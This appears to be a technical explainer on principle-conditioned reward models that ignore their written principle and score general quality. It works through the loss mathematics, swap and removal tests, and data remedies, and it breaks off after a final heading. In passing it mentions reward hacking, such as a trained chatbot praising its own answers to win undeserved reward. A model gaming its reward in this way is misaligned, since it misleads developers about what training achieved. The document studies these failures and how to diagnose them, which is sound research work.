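# Principle-Conditioned Reward Models That Ignore the Principle and Score General Quality

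## Reward models that read a principle, and what it means to ignore it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how well a response answers a prompt. Developers train it on examples of which responses people or other models preferred, then use its scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several drafts. A principle-conditioned reward model also takes a written principle, such as "be concise", and should score the response by that principle. But it can ignore the principle and rank responses by their overall quality instead. The literature has no settled name for this failure, but "collapse" is a convenient one.

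### Learning scores from pairs

The usual training data consists of pairs. An annotator looks at a prompt $x$ and two responses and marks one as chosen, $y_c$, and the other as rejected, $y_r$. Nobody writes down a score. To get scores out of such choices, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the rest in a few lines. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, and divide through:

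$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then adjusts the model to make the observed choices likely, by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.05 if the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the other, and rises to 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. The reward model is normally a pretrained language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns its internal state at the last token (a word or fragment of one) into a single number.

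The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that a score of −14.5 means nothing until one compares it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

Adding a principle $p$ barely changes the notation. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, train reward models for computer code on examples that may carry a written criterion, and the main term of their loss is

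$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p,x,y_c) - r(p,x,y_r)\big)$$

Here "chosen" should mean better by the standard $p$. Suppose the model's score is a sum $q(x,y) + g(p,x)$, where only $q$ depends on the response and only $g$ on the principle. Because the same $p$ appears in both scores, the subtraction removes $g$. The principle can then raise or lower every score without affecting which response wins. It can change which response wins only if it affects the two responses' scores differently.

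### Why developers want the principle as an input

An ordinary reward model gives any two responses to a prompt a single ranking, but which one people prefer often depends on context the prompt leaves out. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical question, where the better answer may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. According to figures cited in the paper, annotators who must choose without such information agree with one another as little as 65% of the time. Their unstated assumptions then become part of the reward model, where nobody can inspect them.

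Conditioning a reward model on a principle could also reduce the need for retraining. A customer service chatbot may need brevity where a research assistant needs detail, and Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardAnything* that each such application typically needs new preference data and another round of training. They propose a scoring function $S(P,Q,X)$ that takes a principle $P$, a prompt $Q$ and a response $X$ and should work for principles absent from its training. One model could then serve many applications, and a developer could change the standard it applies by editing a sentence.

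Developers often want to apply several standards at once. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a common form in which a rubric is a list of criteria $c_1,\dots,c_K$ with weights $w_k$, and the reward is $\sum_k w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$. The method is also now used on more than single responses. The model in *AdaPRA* (2026) takes rubrics as input and evaluates all of an AI agent's work on a data science task, including the files it produces.

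Constitutional AI, the best-known use of written principles in training, works differently. In the original design, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), a separate "feedback model" reads a conversation, two responses and one principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and picks the less harmful response. Its choice, recorded as a probability, becomes a training label. The researchers produced 182,831 comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They trained a reward model on the mixture as they would have on human labels alone.

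A Constitutional AI reward model receives no principle when it scores a response, so it has none to ignore. It learns a blend of the 16 principles used to label its training comparisons, and a developer who wants a different blend has to relabel the comparisons and retrain it. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with its own "instructable" reward model, whose input includes judging principles after the prompt and the response. It describes ordinary and Constitutional AI reward models as learning to give high scores to "generally good responses". A principle-conditioned model that has collapsed does the same, even though its input includes principles.

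### Scalar, yes/no and generative models

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) surveys the different ways reward models produce a verdict. A scalar model, the kind described above, uses a linear layer to output one number. It is fast, but its output includes no explanation.

A yes/no model is a language model that is asked whether a response satisfies a principle and answers "Yes" or "No". Wang and colleagues use the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No" as the reward. Because the reward is a single number, they class this as a scalar model, but it trains on single responses labeled yes or no, while a Bradley-Terry model needs pairs. Generative models write text before or along with the verdict. Yu and colleagues built one that takes a group of responses, writes its reasoning, and then scores and ranks them all. Generative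 models were much slower in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, taking more than ten seconds per task, while models that output a number directly took less than a tenth of a second.

Any of the three types can ignore the principle and score general quality instead. A yes/no model may in effect answer "is this a good response?" whatever question it is given, and a generative model can mention the principle in its reasoning but pick the response it would have picked without it.

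### What collapse is

The definition needs a baseline. A model's general quality preference is the ranking it gives when the developer states no principle. Write $q(x,y)$ for the score with the principle slot left empty. The model has collapsed if, for every principle $p$, every prompt $x$ and every two responses,

$$r(p,x,y_1) > r(p,x,y_2) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad q(x,y_1) > q(x,y_2)$$

The condition constrains the order of the responses but not the size of their scores. It also treats general quality as separate from the principles. Wang and colleagues made the same separation in their training data. They removed every principle called "helpfulness", 4.5% of the raw total, because their source used the word to mean an overall judgment of the response.

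For example, the prompt "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" could have two correct responses. The thorough one has four paragraphs on chlorophyll, the yellow and red pigments, and the effect of weather. The short one is a single sentence: trees stop making chlorophyll, so the green fades and other pigments show. We assume the thorough response is better when no principle is given. The scores below are invented.

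| Principle | Working model: thorough answer | Working model: short answer | Collapsed model: thorough answer | Collapsed model: short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| "be thorough" | 2.6 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| "be concise" | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 |

In the working model, "be concise" reverses the ranking of the two answers. In the collapsed model, the thorough answer leads by 1.5 points in every row, so its predicted probability of winning stays at 82%. The thorough answer's score does drop from 2.3 to 1.1 when the principle changes, and a developer who looked only at that score might conclude that the model was responding to the request for brevity.

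The "be thorough" row cannot distinguish the working model from the collapsed one, since both rank the thorough answer first. The "be concise" row is a conflict pair, in which the principle favours the response with lower general quality. If an annotator labels it correctly, the working model's loss is 0.20 and the collapsed model's is 1.70. Training therefore penalises collapse only on conflict pairs, which are rare when most principles in the data favour the generally better response.

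The closest published description of this failure is from Pitis and colleagues, who were surprised to find that models sometimes "completely ignore additional context and return their unconditioned prediction". Few real models are likely to meet the definition for every principle and every pair, and a model can respond to one part of an instruction and miss another.

Robotics offers a clear analogue, though the text there states the task itself. *CriticHack* (2026) used a reward model called Robometer to rescore 3,584 recorded attempts by a robot to open a drawer, changing only the written instruction. An unrelated instruction lowered every score, so the model does use the text, but changing which drawer the text named had little effect. Under "open the middle drawer", attempts that succeeded got an average success probability of 0.68, and attempts on the wrong object got 0.62. A test that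 used only the unrelated instruction would have missed this failure. Given "open the top drawer", a second model, RoboReward-8B, still rated attempts that opened the middle drawer slightly higher, at 4.91 against 4.83 on a five-point scale.

### Faults that resemble collapse

A model can misunderstand a principle. It might take "be concise" as a remark about formatting and prefer a long answer without bullet points to a short one with them. Its ranking then changes with the principle, but in the wrong direction or for the wrong reason. Pitis and colleagues distinguish this from ignoring the principle when they write that models "ignore or confuse" added context. The remedies presumably differ, since clearer wording may help a model that misunderstands the principle but does nothing for one that ignores it.

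A reward model can also fail because its general judgment is weak, even if it follows the principle. A model that cannot tell which of two programs runs faster will do badly under "prefer the faster program" however closely it follows the instruction. Paul and colleagues tested dozens of existing reward models on code and found that many performed close to chance on criteria other than correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B picked the better program 80% of the time for correctness, but only 55% to 58% of the time for speed, memory use, readability and security, where chance is 50%. These figures alone do not show collapse, because the test measured accuracy under each criterion, not whether changing the criterion changed the ranking. A model that ranked everything by correctness would also score near 50% on pairs of equally correct programs. Conflict pairs separate the two faults better, because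 a weak judge gets about half of them right, while a collapsed model with good general judgment gets nearly all of them wrong.

The last fault is sensitivity to wording rather than meaning. If "be concise" and "keep it short" produce different rankings, the principle has an effect, but the model is responding to its phrasing. Such a model could look healthy to a tester who only counts how often verdicts change, so a good test also checks the direction of each change. A model can also be too sensitive to how the response is worded. *DynaCF* (2026) measures this by rewriting the chosen response to remove surface features such as formatting, tone and verbosity while keeping its content, then checking whether the model now prefers the rejected one. This doesn't test for collapse, because the prompt stays fixed and no principle changes. However, which features count as superficial depends on the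 principle. Length is a distraction when the model is judging correctness, but it is most of what the model should judge under "be concise".

### What it costs a developer

The main reason to put the principle in the input is to steer reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model writes responses and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score higher. For example, when Sun and colleagues' language model picked up habits that earned undeserved reward, such as praising its own answers, they wrote a new principle to counter each one. They kept the same reward model and collected no new preference data.

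With a collapsed reward model, this would not have worked. The algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ (the language model under training) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(p,x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where the second term penalises drift from the starting model. Put in the collapsed form $r = q(x,y) + g(p,x)$. The $g$ part does not depend on the response, so it adds the same amount for every possible policy, and the best policy is the same for "be concise" as for "be thorough". If a collapsed model stretches or squeezes its scores as the principle changes, training may push harder or more gently, but still towards generally good responses. A developer who rewrites the principle and pays for a second training run gets, near enough, the first chatbot again.

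A rubric does not prevent a reward model from ignoring the principle. If every criterion score $s(c_k,x,y)$ is $q(x,y)$ plus a term that does not depend on the response, the weighted sum is $q(x,y)$ times the total weight, plus a constant for each prompt. A rubric with ten positively weighted criteria then ranks responses to a prompt in the same order as a rubric with one, whatever the weights are.

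The training run shows few signs of this problem. The average reward rises as usual because the language model really is getting better at what the reward model measures, and the reward model can still score well on any benchmark that tests only for overall response quality.

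## A worked example: why the principle goes unused, and how swapping or removing it shows this

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training examples. Each contains a prompt, two responses, a principle, and a label for the response that is better by that principle. In 900 of them, an agreement rate of 90%, the principle favours the response with higher general quality, as "be thorough" does with the two answers about autumn leaves. The other 100 are conflict pairs, where the principle favours the other response, as "be concise" does with the same two answers. Real data can be similarly skewed. Pitis and colleagues noted that in the only earlier dataset of this kind, preferences with a stated context correlated highly with preferences with no context.

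### How far general quality gets

A model that ignores the principle and ranks by general quality gets 900 of the 1,000 pairs right. To find its lowest possible loss, let it give the generally better response the same lead of $m$ points in every pair. Its average loss is

$$L(m) = -0.9\log\sigma(m) - 0.1\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is smallest where $\sigma(m)=0.9$, at a lead of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points. The loss there is 0.325 nats (using natural logarithms). A model that scores both responses equally has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693, so general quality alone removes more than half of the loss that training starts with. At a 50% agreement rate, the best lead would be zero and the loss would stay at 0.693.

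Collapse is still not the best solution. A model that followed every principle could bring the loss close to zero, about 0.325 nats below that of a model that ignores them. Whether training gets that far depends on how hard it is to learn to use the principle. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each pair pulls on the scores with a strength of one minus the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. At the start that strength is 0.5 for every pair, so the 900 pairs that favour the generally better answer outweigh the 100 that favour the worse one. A pretrained language model can presumably tell a good answer from a poor one already, so it should learn to score general quality quickly. Once the better answer leads by 2.2 points, each of the 900 agreeing pairs pulls with a strength of 0.1 and each of the 100 conflicting pairs with 0.9. Each group's total pull is then 90, and widening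 the lead no longer lowers the loss.

To improve further, the model has to distinguish the conflict pairs from the rest. It could use the principle, but then it has to work out what the principle requires and check both responses against it. It could instead memorise the exceptions. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that nearly every training pair contains different responses, so a reward model can lower its loss by widening the gap within each pair without using the prompt. It can do the same without using the principle. A large enough model can learn the 100 exceptions one by one, from peculiarities of their responses, and reach a training loss near zero. On new pairs it will still be right only about 90% of the time, since nothing it memorised applies to them.

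Labeling mistakes make it harder for the model to learn from pairs where the principle conflicts with general quality. If annotators mislabel 5% of the examples at random, this flips the labels on 45 of the 900 agreeing pairs and 5 of the 100 conflict pairs. Of the 140 labels that then contradict general quality, 95 reflect genuine conflicts and 45, nearly a third, are mistakes. A model that ignores the principle matches 86% of the labels, with a best loss of 0.405, while one that follows every principle matches 95%, with a best loss of 0.199. Reading the principle therefore reduces the loss by 0.206 nats, compared with 0.325 when there are no mistakes.

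The agreement rate affects both problems, as the table shows. Its middle column assumes that every label is correct.

| Agreement rate | Best loss when ignoring the principle (nats) | Share of labels against general quality that are mistakes, with 5% label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 5% |
| 70% | 0.611 | 11% |
| 80% | 0.500 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.325 | 32% |
| 95% | 0.199 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.056 | 84% |

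At 95% agreement, half of the apparent conflicts are mistakes, so a developer might reasonably decide that they are all noise. Even at 90%, cleaning the data by dropping every example whose label disagrees with an accurate ordinary reward model would delete the 95 genuine conflicts along with the 45 mistakes.

Collecting more of the same data leaves these proportions unchanged. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for simple models whose scores are weighted sums of features. Some features determine which response is better, while others, called spurious, only correlate with it. Training gives weight to a spurious feature if chosen responses have more of it on average, or if it correlates with a feature that matters. More examples from the same source make the estimate of that weight more precise but don't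 shrink the weight itself.

The proof assumes small score differences, but the trained neural networks behaved similarly. When the researchers reversed the correlation at test time, the networks' accuracy levelled off at about 25% and did not rise with more training examples.

### The same shortcut in other reward models

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a feature that predicts the training labels but is not what the developer wants it to judge. Reward models often do this. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, list response length, formatting and sycophancy as typical cases. For example, annotators prefer detailed answers, which are longer, so the model learns to reward length. In reward hacking, a language model earns high scores without doing what the developer intended. *Rectifying Shortcut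 Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* treats reward hacking in general as a product of such shortcuts.

Mao and colleagues found a failure closer to collapse, because the neglected information was part of the model's input. They took a published reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, and measured the score gap between the two responses in pairs from its own training data. Then they replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred near their original values. This means much of the gap between responses did not depend on the prompt. The evidence is limited because both responses are off topic under an unrelated prompt, and it is unclear which one a good model should prefer. Under a different principle, there usually is a right answer, so swapping principles is a cleaner test than swapping prompts.

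In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues built a dataset much like the one constructed here, with the longer response chosen in 80% of pairs. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on it and split its score gaps into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that depends on the responses alone. The response-only part grew fast for pairs where the longer response was chosen and fell for the others. The model also learned something from the prompts, but more slowly.

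In their language model experiment, Moya and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses. They fine-tuned a model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, while details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby only correlated with it. The model chose correctly 92% of the time when the correlation held and 64% when the researchers reversed it.

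*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) tested how strong a correlation has to be before agents trained by reinforcement learning to use tools come to rely on it. A superficial cue in the prompt coincided with one kind of task in a set share of the training examples. When that share was 80% or more, the cue led agents to run needless searches on maths problems. At 70% or less, the habit largely disappeared. A 90% agreement rate is within the range where agents relied on the cue. But the paper leaves open whether the same threshold holds for other cues or larger training runs, so it does not establish a safe limit for reward models.

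General quality is also an unusual shortcut because the generally better response is the right choice in 90% of the constructed examples. Length, by contrast, has little to do with whether a response follows the principle "be accurate". When no principle is given, the developer wants the model to rank by general quality. The aim is therefore to keep that ranking but make the model depart from it when a principle requires.

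### Scores that move while rankings stay put

A developer who suspects collapse can be misled by changing the principle and watching the scores, as the invented scores for the autumn leaves answers showed. Any part of the score that is the same for both responses cancels when the model compares them. The loss therefore doesn't constrain that part, and its value for each principle is a by-product of weight changes made for other reasons.

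The cancellation applies to any term that depends only on the prompt, whether or not it involves a principle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that adding such a term to the reward leaves the likelihood of every preference unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, note that it also doesn't change which of several responses to one prompt is picked as the best.

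The offset does matter when comparing scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score, calculated from separately generated responses. This preserved the rankings within each prompt but replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses, depending on the reward model. The average helpfulness of the selection fell for all six main models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who filters a pool of responses written under different principles could see the selection change in a similar way when the principles change, and mistake this for evidence that the model follows them.

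Yes/no models need separate treatment because they train on single responses, so the principle's own effect on the score doesn't cancel as it would between two responses to the same principle. Suppose half of the examples have a principle that 80% of responses satisfy, and the other half have one that 30% satisfy. A model that always answers "yes" to the common one and "no" to the rare one is right 75% of the time. Without the principle, its best guess is always "yes", which is right 55% of the time. Deleting the principle therefore lowers its accuracy by 20 points, even though it never checked a response against a principle. A test for collapse in a yes/no model has to examine how it ranks responses under the same principle.

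### Training twins without the principle

A developer can test what the principle contributes by training three models from the same starting point, on the same pairs, with the same settings. The first model gets the real principles. The second gets shuffled principles, so each example keeps its responses and label but has a principle from another example. The third gets no principles. The second model is a fairer comparison than the third because its inputs have the same length, vocabulary and format as the first model's, and only the match between principle and label is gone.

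On 1,000 new pairs with correct labels and the same agreement rate, a model that follows every principle scores 100%, and the twins should score about 90%. If the main model also scores 90%, it has learned nothing useful from the principles.

The whole range between success and collapse is thus ten points, which makes small gaps easy to underrate. If a model gets every agreeing pair right and a fraction $f$ of the conflict pairs, its accuracy is

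$$a + (1-a)f$$

where $a$ is the agreement rate. An accuracy of 92% in the example means that $f$ is 20%: the model follows the principle in one conflict pair out of five. At 99% agreement, the same $f$ would raise accuracy by only 0.2 points, and most evaluations would miss it.

Chance variation can easily hide a gap of this size. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is about one percentage point. Two models can also differ for reasons unrelated to the principle. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small reward models with the same configuration, the retrained versions disagreed on the order of 15% to 19% of pairs. Counting the pairs on which the main model and its twin disagree therefore proves little. A better test compares the two models' accuracies, each averaged over several training runs.

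The twins can also do better than 90% if the responses reveal the principle. Suppose the developer had produced the conflict pairs by asking a language model for one-sentence answers, and such answers appeared nowhere else in the data. A twin could learn that one-sentence answers win and get nearly everything right without access to the principle. The gap between the main model and its twins would then be small even if the main model used the principle in every comparison. A twin that beats the agreement rate is therefore a reason to inspect the data before drawing conclusions about the main model.

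### Swapping principles in a trained model

A swap test needs only one trained model. The developer replaces the principle for each test pair with a different one chosen at random, runs the model again and counts how many rankings change. The number that should change depends on how often the old and new principles imply different rankings.

Assume the new principle is equally likely to conflict with general quality whether or not the old one did. Then 90 of the 900 agreeing pairs receive a principle that conflicts, and 90 of the 100 conflict pairs receive one that agrees. A model that follows principles perfectly should change its ranking on all 180 pairs, a flip rate of 18%. Its accuracy against the original labels, which are now out of date for those pairs, falls from 100% to 82%. A collapsed model changes no rankings and stays at 90%. The collapsed model therefore scores higher than the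 perfect one after the swap, and the perfect model's accuracy drops because it uses the principle.

The expected flip rate is $2a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the agreement rate. This is 50% at an agreement rate of one half but only 2% at 99%. These figures are upper limits for random swaps, because if the conflicts cluster in certain pairs, a random replacement more often favours the same response as the original. For example, suppose all the conflicts come from 200 pairs, and in each of these pairs half of the principles favour each response. The agreement rate is still 90%, but a perfect model changes only 10% of its rankings.

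The flip rate also doesn't measure whether rankings change in the direction the principle requires. A model could rank by general quality but reverse a random 10% of pairs for any particular wording of the principle. Two different principles produce different reversals, so the swap changes 18% of its rankings, the same as for the perfect model. The table compares this model with three others, including a "half-follower" that ranks a random half of the pairs by the principle and the rest by general quality.

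| Model | Accuracy before the swap | Accuracy after it, on the original labels | Rankings changed by the swap | Rankings changed by rewording the principle | Accuracy on conflict pairs before the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 82% | 18% | 0% | 100% |
| Half-follower | 95% | 86% | 9% | 0% | 50% |
| Sensitive to wording only | 82% | 82% | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| Collapsed | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

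Rewording the principle without changing its meaning exposes a model that responds only to wording. *RMGAP* (2026) does this for preferences expressed in the prompt, counting a case as consistent only if three paraphrases all produce the same ranking of the responses. A model that ignores the principle also passes this check perfectly, so consistency alone doesn't show that a model uses the principle. But testers can use the result to estimate how much of a flip rate to discount as sensitivity to wording.

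Accuracy on conflict pairs separates the models most clearly and requires no swap. It should appear next to accuracy on agreeing pairs, because a model that preferred worse responses would get every conflict pair right. Moya and colleagues report the difference between the two accuracies for their spurious features, and in one of their neural network experiments it was about 70 points. In the constructed example, the difference would be 0 points for a perfect model and 100 for a collapsed one.

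Label errors distort the conflict-pair figure more than any other figure. If a tester picks out the 140 examples whose labels contradict general quality, a collapsed model still gets none of them right, but a perfect model gets only 95 right, or 68%, because the other 45 labels are wrong. The tester needs to check the labels of these examples before using them as a test.

Random replacement is also wasteful, because most of the new principles favor the same response as the old ones. A tester who can relabel the pairs should choose replacements that reverse the correct ranking. A perfect model would then reverse every ranking, while a model that ignores the principle would reverse none. Negating the original principle is the obvious way to get such replacements, but a model may fail on them only because it handles negation badly.

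### Removing the principle from a trained model

Deleting the principle at evaluation is even easier than swapping it, since nobody has to find replacements. In the example, a perfect model that falls back on general quality when the principle is missing drops from 100% to 90%, while a collapsed model should stay at 90%. But if every training example included a principle, an input without one is unfamiliar and could lower a collapsed model's accuracy too. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the model had been using the principle. A developer can avoid this by leaving the principle out of some training examples.

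Removing an input can also make a model seem to use it less than it does. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that score solutions to maths problems. In one set of trials, a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem, and its picks were correct 66.5% of the time on average across four benchmarks. When the researchers deleted the problem and left only the solutions, accuracy was 66.1%. This result alone would suggest that the model ignored the problem.

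But when Xu and colleagues paired solutions with the wrong problems, the scores changed more than when they deleted the problems, and the rankings were less stable. On some benchmarks, changing the numbers in a problem had the largest effect on scores. A likely explanation is that a worked solution reveals most of the problem, so the model can score the solution without seeing the problem, but a mismatched problem still affects the score. A principle-conditioned model could likewise infer a missing principle from the responses, so when deletion has little effect, evaluators should run a swap test before calling the model collapsed.

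### Changing the data so that the principle matters

A remedy has to raise the lowest loss that a model can reach without reading the principle. Three changes to the training data do this: giving conflict pairs more weight, adding reversal pairs, and adding principles that are irrelevant to both responses. The table shows the lowest average loss for three kinds of model when each change is applied to the 1,000 pairs, assuming correct labels. The memorising model learns each pair of responses individually.

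| Training data | Follows the principle | Ignores it, ranks by general quality | Ignores it, memorises the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 pairs | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Conflict pairs weighted ninefold | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A reversal partner for every pair | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| An irrelevant principle for every pair, with a "no preference" target | 0.347 | 0.611 | 0.562 |

**Weighting.** Giving the 100 conflict pairs nine times the weight makes them count as much as the other 900, so ranking by general quality does no better than guessing. This needs no new data, but it doesn't address memorisation, and it amplifies label errors. In the version with 5% errors, the developer can't tell genuine conflicts from mistakes and has to upweight all 140 examples. Balancing them against the other 860 takes a weight of about 6.1, which raises the mistakes' share of the total weight from 5%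 to 16%. It would be better to have someone recheck those 140 labels first, which would catch 45 of the 50 mistakes.

Published reweighting methods are only indirect evidence here, because they target other shortcuts. *DynaCF* gives less weight to examples whose ranking depends on surface features of the chosen response, and recomputes the weights as the model learns. This raised accuracy on RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, from 69.0% to 73.1%. Weights computed once, before training, lowered it to 66.4%, which shows that poorly chosen weights can be worse than none. Fixed weights may not cause the same problem for conflict pairs, since whether a pair is a conflict does not change during training.

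**Reversal pairs.** Here the same two responses appear twice, under principles that favour different ones. The thorough answer about leaves wins under "be thorough" and the short one wins under "be concise". If a model ignores the principle, it must give the thorough answer the same lead $d$ both times, and its combined loss is

$$-\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d) \;\ge\; 2\ln 2$$

A model cannot get below this limit by memorising responses, and the label error rate does not rise as long as annotators label the new examples as carefully as the old ones. The difficulty is finding principles that reverse the verdict. This is easy for two reasonable answers of different length, but if one response is worse by every sensible standard, only a contrived principle such as "include a factual error" will work.

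Reversal pairs raise the training loss of a model that ignores the principle, but they don't guarantee that training produces a model that follows it. Mao and colleagues built something similar from SHP, a public preference dataset. They copied examples and added an instruction to make the response as long or as short as possible, choosing whichever made the originally rejected response win. Ordinary training on the mixture produced a model that strongly preferred the originally rejected responses, whatever the prompt. It averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 52.0% for a model trained on the original examples alone. The researchers attribute this to length being an easy feature to learn from.

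The way the data was built may have contributed. The added instruction always reversed the verdict, so a model could learn to switch its preference whenever an instruction was present, regardless of its content. A safer design states a principle in both the original and the reversed version of each comparison, and makes each principle agree with general quality in some pairs and conflict with it in others.

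Mao and colleagues recovered most of the loss by reordering the training examples. Their method postpones examples where the response-only part of the score gap is already large, and it brought the RewardBench average back to 51.6%.

**Irrelevant principles.** The two answers about leaves are equally good by the standard "use metric units", since neither contains a measurement. A developer can add this principle to the pair and train the model to have no preference. If the model gives one response a lead of $m$, the loss is

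$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest, at $\ln 2$, when $m$ is zero. That minimum is why even a perfect model has a loss of 0.347 in the table. The pull on the lead is $\sigma(m)-\tfrac12$. For a collapsed model with a lead of 2.2 points it is 0.4, and for a model that is already indifferent it is zero.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) covers ties in general, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in some spurious feature. The ties most useful for training tend to be those where the model scores one response far above the other. In a version of the hotel task, Moya and colleagues added 500 ties to the training data and tested with the correlations reversed. Accuracy was 92.1% when they picked the ties with the largest score gaps and 74.6% when they picked at random. For a principle-conditioned model, this suggests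 attaching irrelevant principles to pairs with a large difference in general quality.

Ties have performed well against ordinary shortcuts. In the original hotel experiment, they raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64% to 87% and left ordinary accuracy at 92%. But they don't rule out collapse, because a model could learn to recognise irrelevant principles, express no preference there, and rank by general quality everywhere else. Its loss on the expanded dataset would be 0.509, better than either model that ignores the principle, but it would still get every conflict pair wrong. Training on irrelevant principles also commits the developer to a model that expresses no preference when the principle doesn't apply, and some applications would work better if the model fell back on general quality.

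Other researchers change the loss instead of the data, but their methods are harder to adapt to this problem. Li and colleagues penalize the information that the model's internal state carries about a named feature, such as length. A principle-conditioned model would need information about length to apply "be concise". *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a signal for how well a response matches its prompt, measured by trying to reconstruct the prompt from the response. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. However, a response can match its prompt without satisfying the principle. Both answers about autumn leaves match the question, so the signal does little to make the model prefer the short one when the principle calls for brevity.

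## SALMON: training on negated principles

Negating a principle is an easy way to make conflict pairs. A response that wins under "be polite" should lose under "be rude", so a developer can reverse the label without collecting a new response or judgment. In 2023, Sun and colleagues used data of this kind to train SALMON, an early reward model with principles in its input. They then used SALMON to train Dromedary-2, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA-2-70b. Dromedary-2 scored 7.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a chatbot's answers, compared with 6.88 for Meta's own LLaMA-2-Chat. Those results are now dated, but the way the researchers built the data still matters because negation leaves the reward model a shortcut.

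### From two responses to one label

The reward model first trained on 320,000 ordinary comparisons with no principles attached. Half came from SHP and half from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. The model therefore had a general quality preference before it saw its first principle. The principle data came from a much smaller set of about 9,800 prompts, which Sun and colleagues processed as follows:

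1. The language model that they wanted to improve wrote two responses, A and B.
2. The same model acted as judge. For each of ten principles, it read a question asking which response was better by that principle. The preference score was the log-probability of answering "A" minus that of answering "B".
3. The judge answered again with the responses in the opposite order. Averaging the two scores offsets any habit of favouring whichever response comes first.
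4. The researchers drew a random subset of the principles and replaced some of them, also at random, with negated versions.
5. The principle with the largest score difference decided which response won. If it was a negated principle, its score changed sign first.

In symbols, let $d_p$ be the score for principle $p$, and let $s_p$ be $-1$ if the principle is negated and $+1$ otherwise. Response A wins if

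$$s_{p^*}\, d_{p^*} > 0, \qquad p^* = \arg\max_p |d_p|$$

The paper's appendix includes an example with three principles, one of which ("Ethical") is negated. For simplicity, the example gives each response its own score, although the method needs only the difference between the scores.

| Principle | Response A | Response B | A minus B | After negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
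| Ethical (negated) | 3 | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

The scores differ most on "Ethical", so that principle determines the label. Because it is negated, A wins for being judged less ethical. Without the negation, B would have won, even though A is better by the other two principles.

The reward model then receives all three principles, followed by the line "A good response should meet all of the above criteria". But the label depends on only one principle, and the text does not indicate which. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, allow a principle to state priorities among its criteria.

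The largest-difference rule may also remove some of the conflicts that the data needs. Suppose the judge's scores depend partly on general quality, which gives the thorough answer about autumn leaves a 2-point advantage under every principle. "Concise" adds 3 points to the short answer, so the short answer leads by 1. "Comprehensive", another of the ten principles, adds 1 point to the thorough answer, so the thorough answer leads by 3. If an example contains both principles, "Comprehensive" decides the label, and the label no longer conflicts with general quality. When a principle and general quality favor different answers, their effects partly cancel, so the score difference under that principle is smaller and less likely to decide the label.

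There is some indirect evidence that the judge's verdicts changed less with the principle than they should have. Sun and colleagues tested the judge on Anthropic's human comparisons. When they asked it to pick the more helpful response, it matched 68.4% of the helpfulness labels and 44.2% of the harmlessness labels. When they asked for the more harmless one, it matched 67.2% and 54.3%. The second question should have greatly improved its agreement with the harmlessness labels, but it still did little better than chance on them. The evidence is indirect because these questions differ from the ones that produced the training labels.

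### What negation adds

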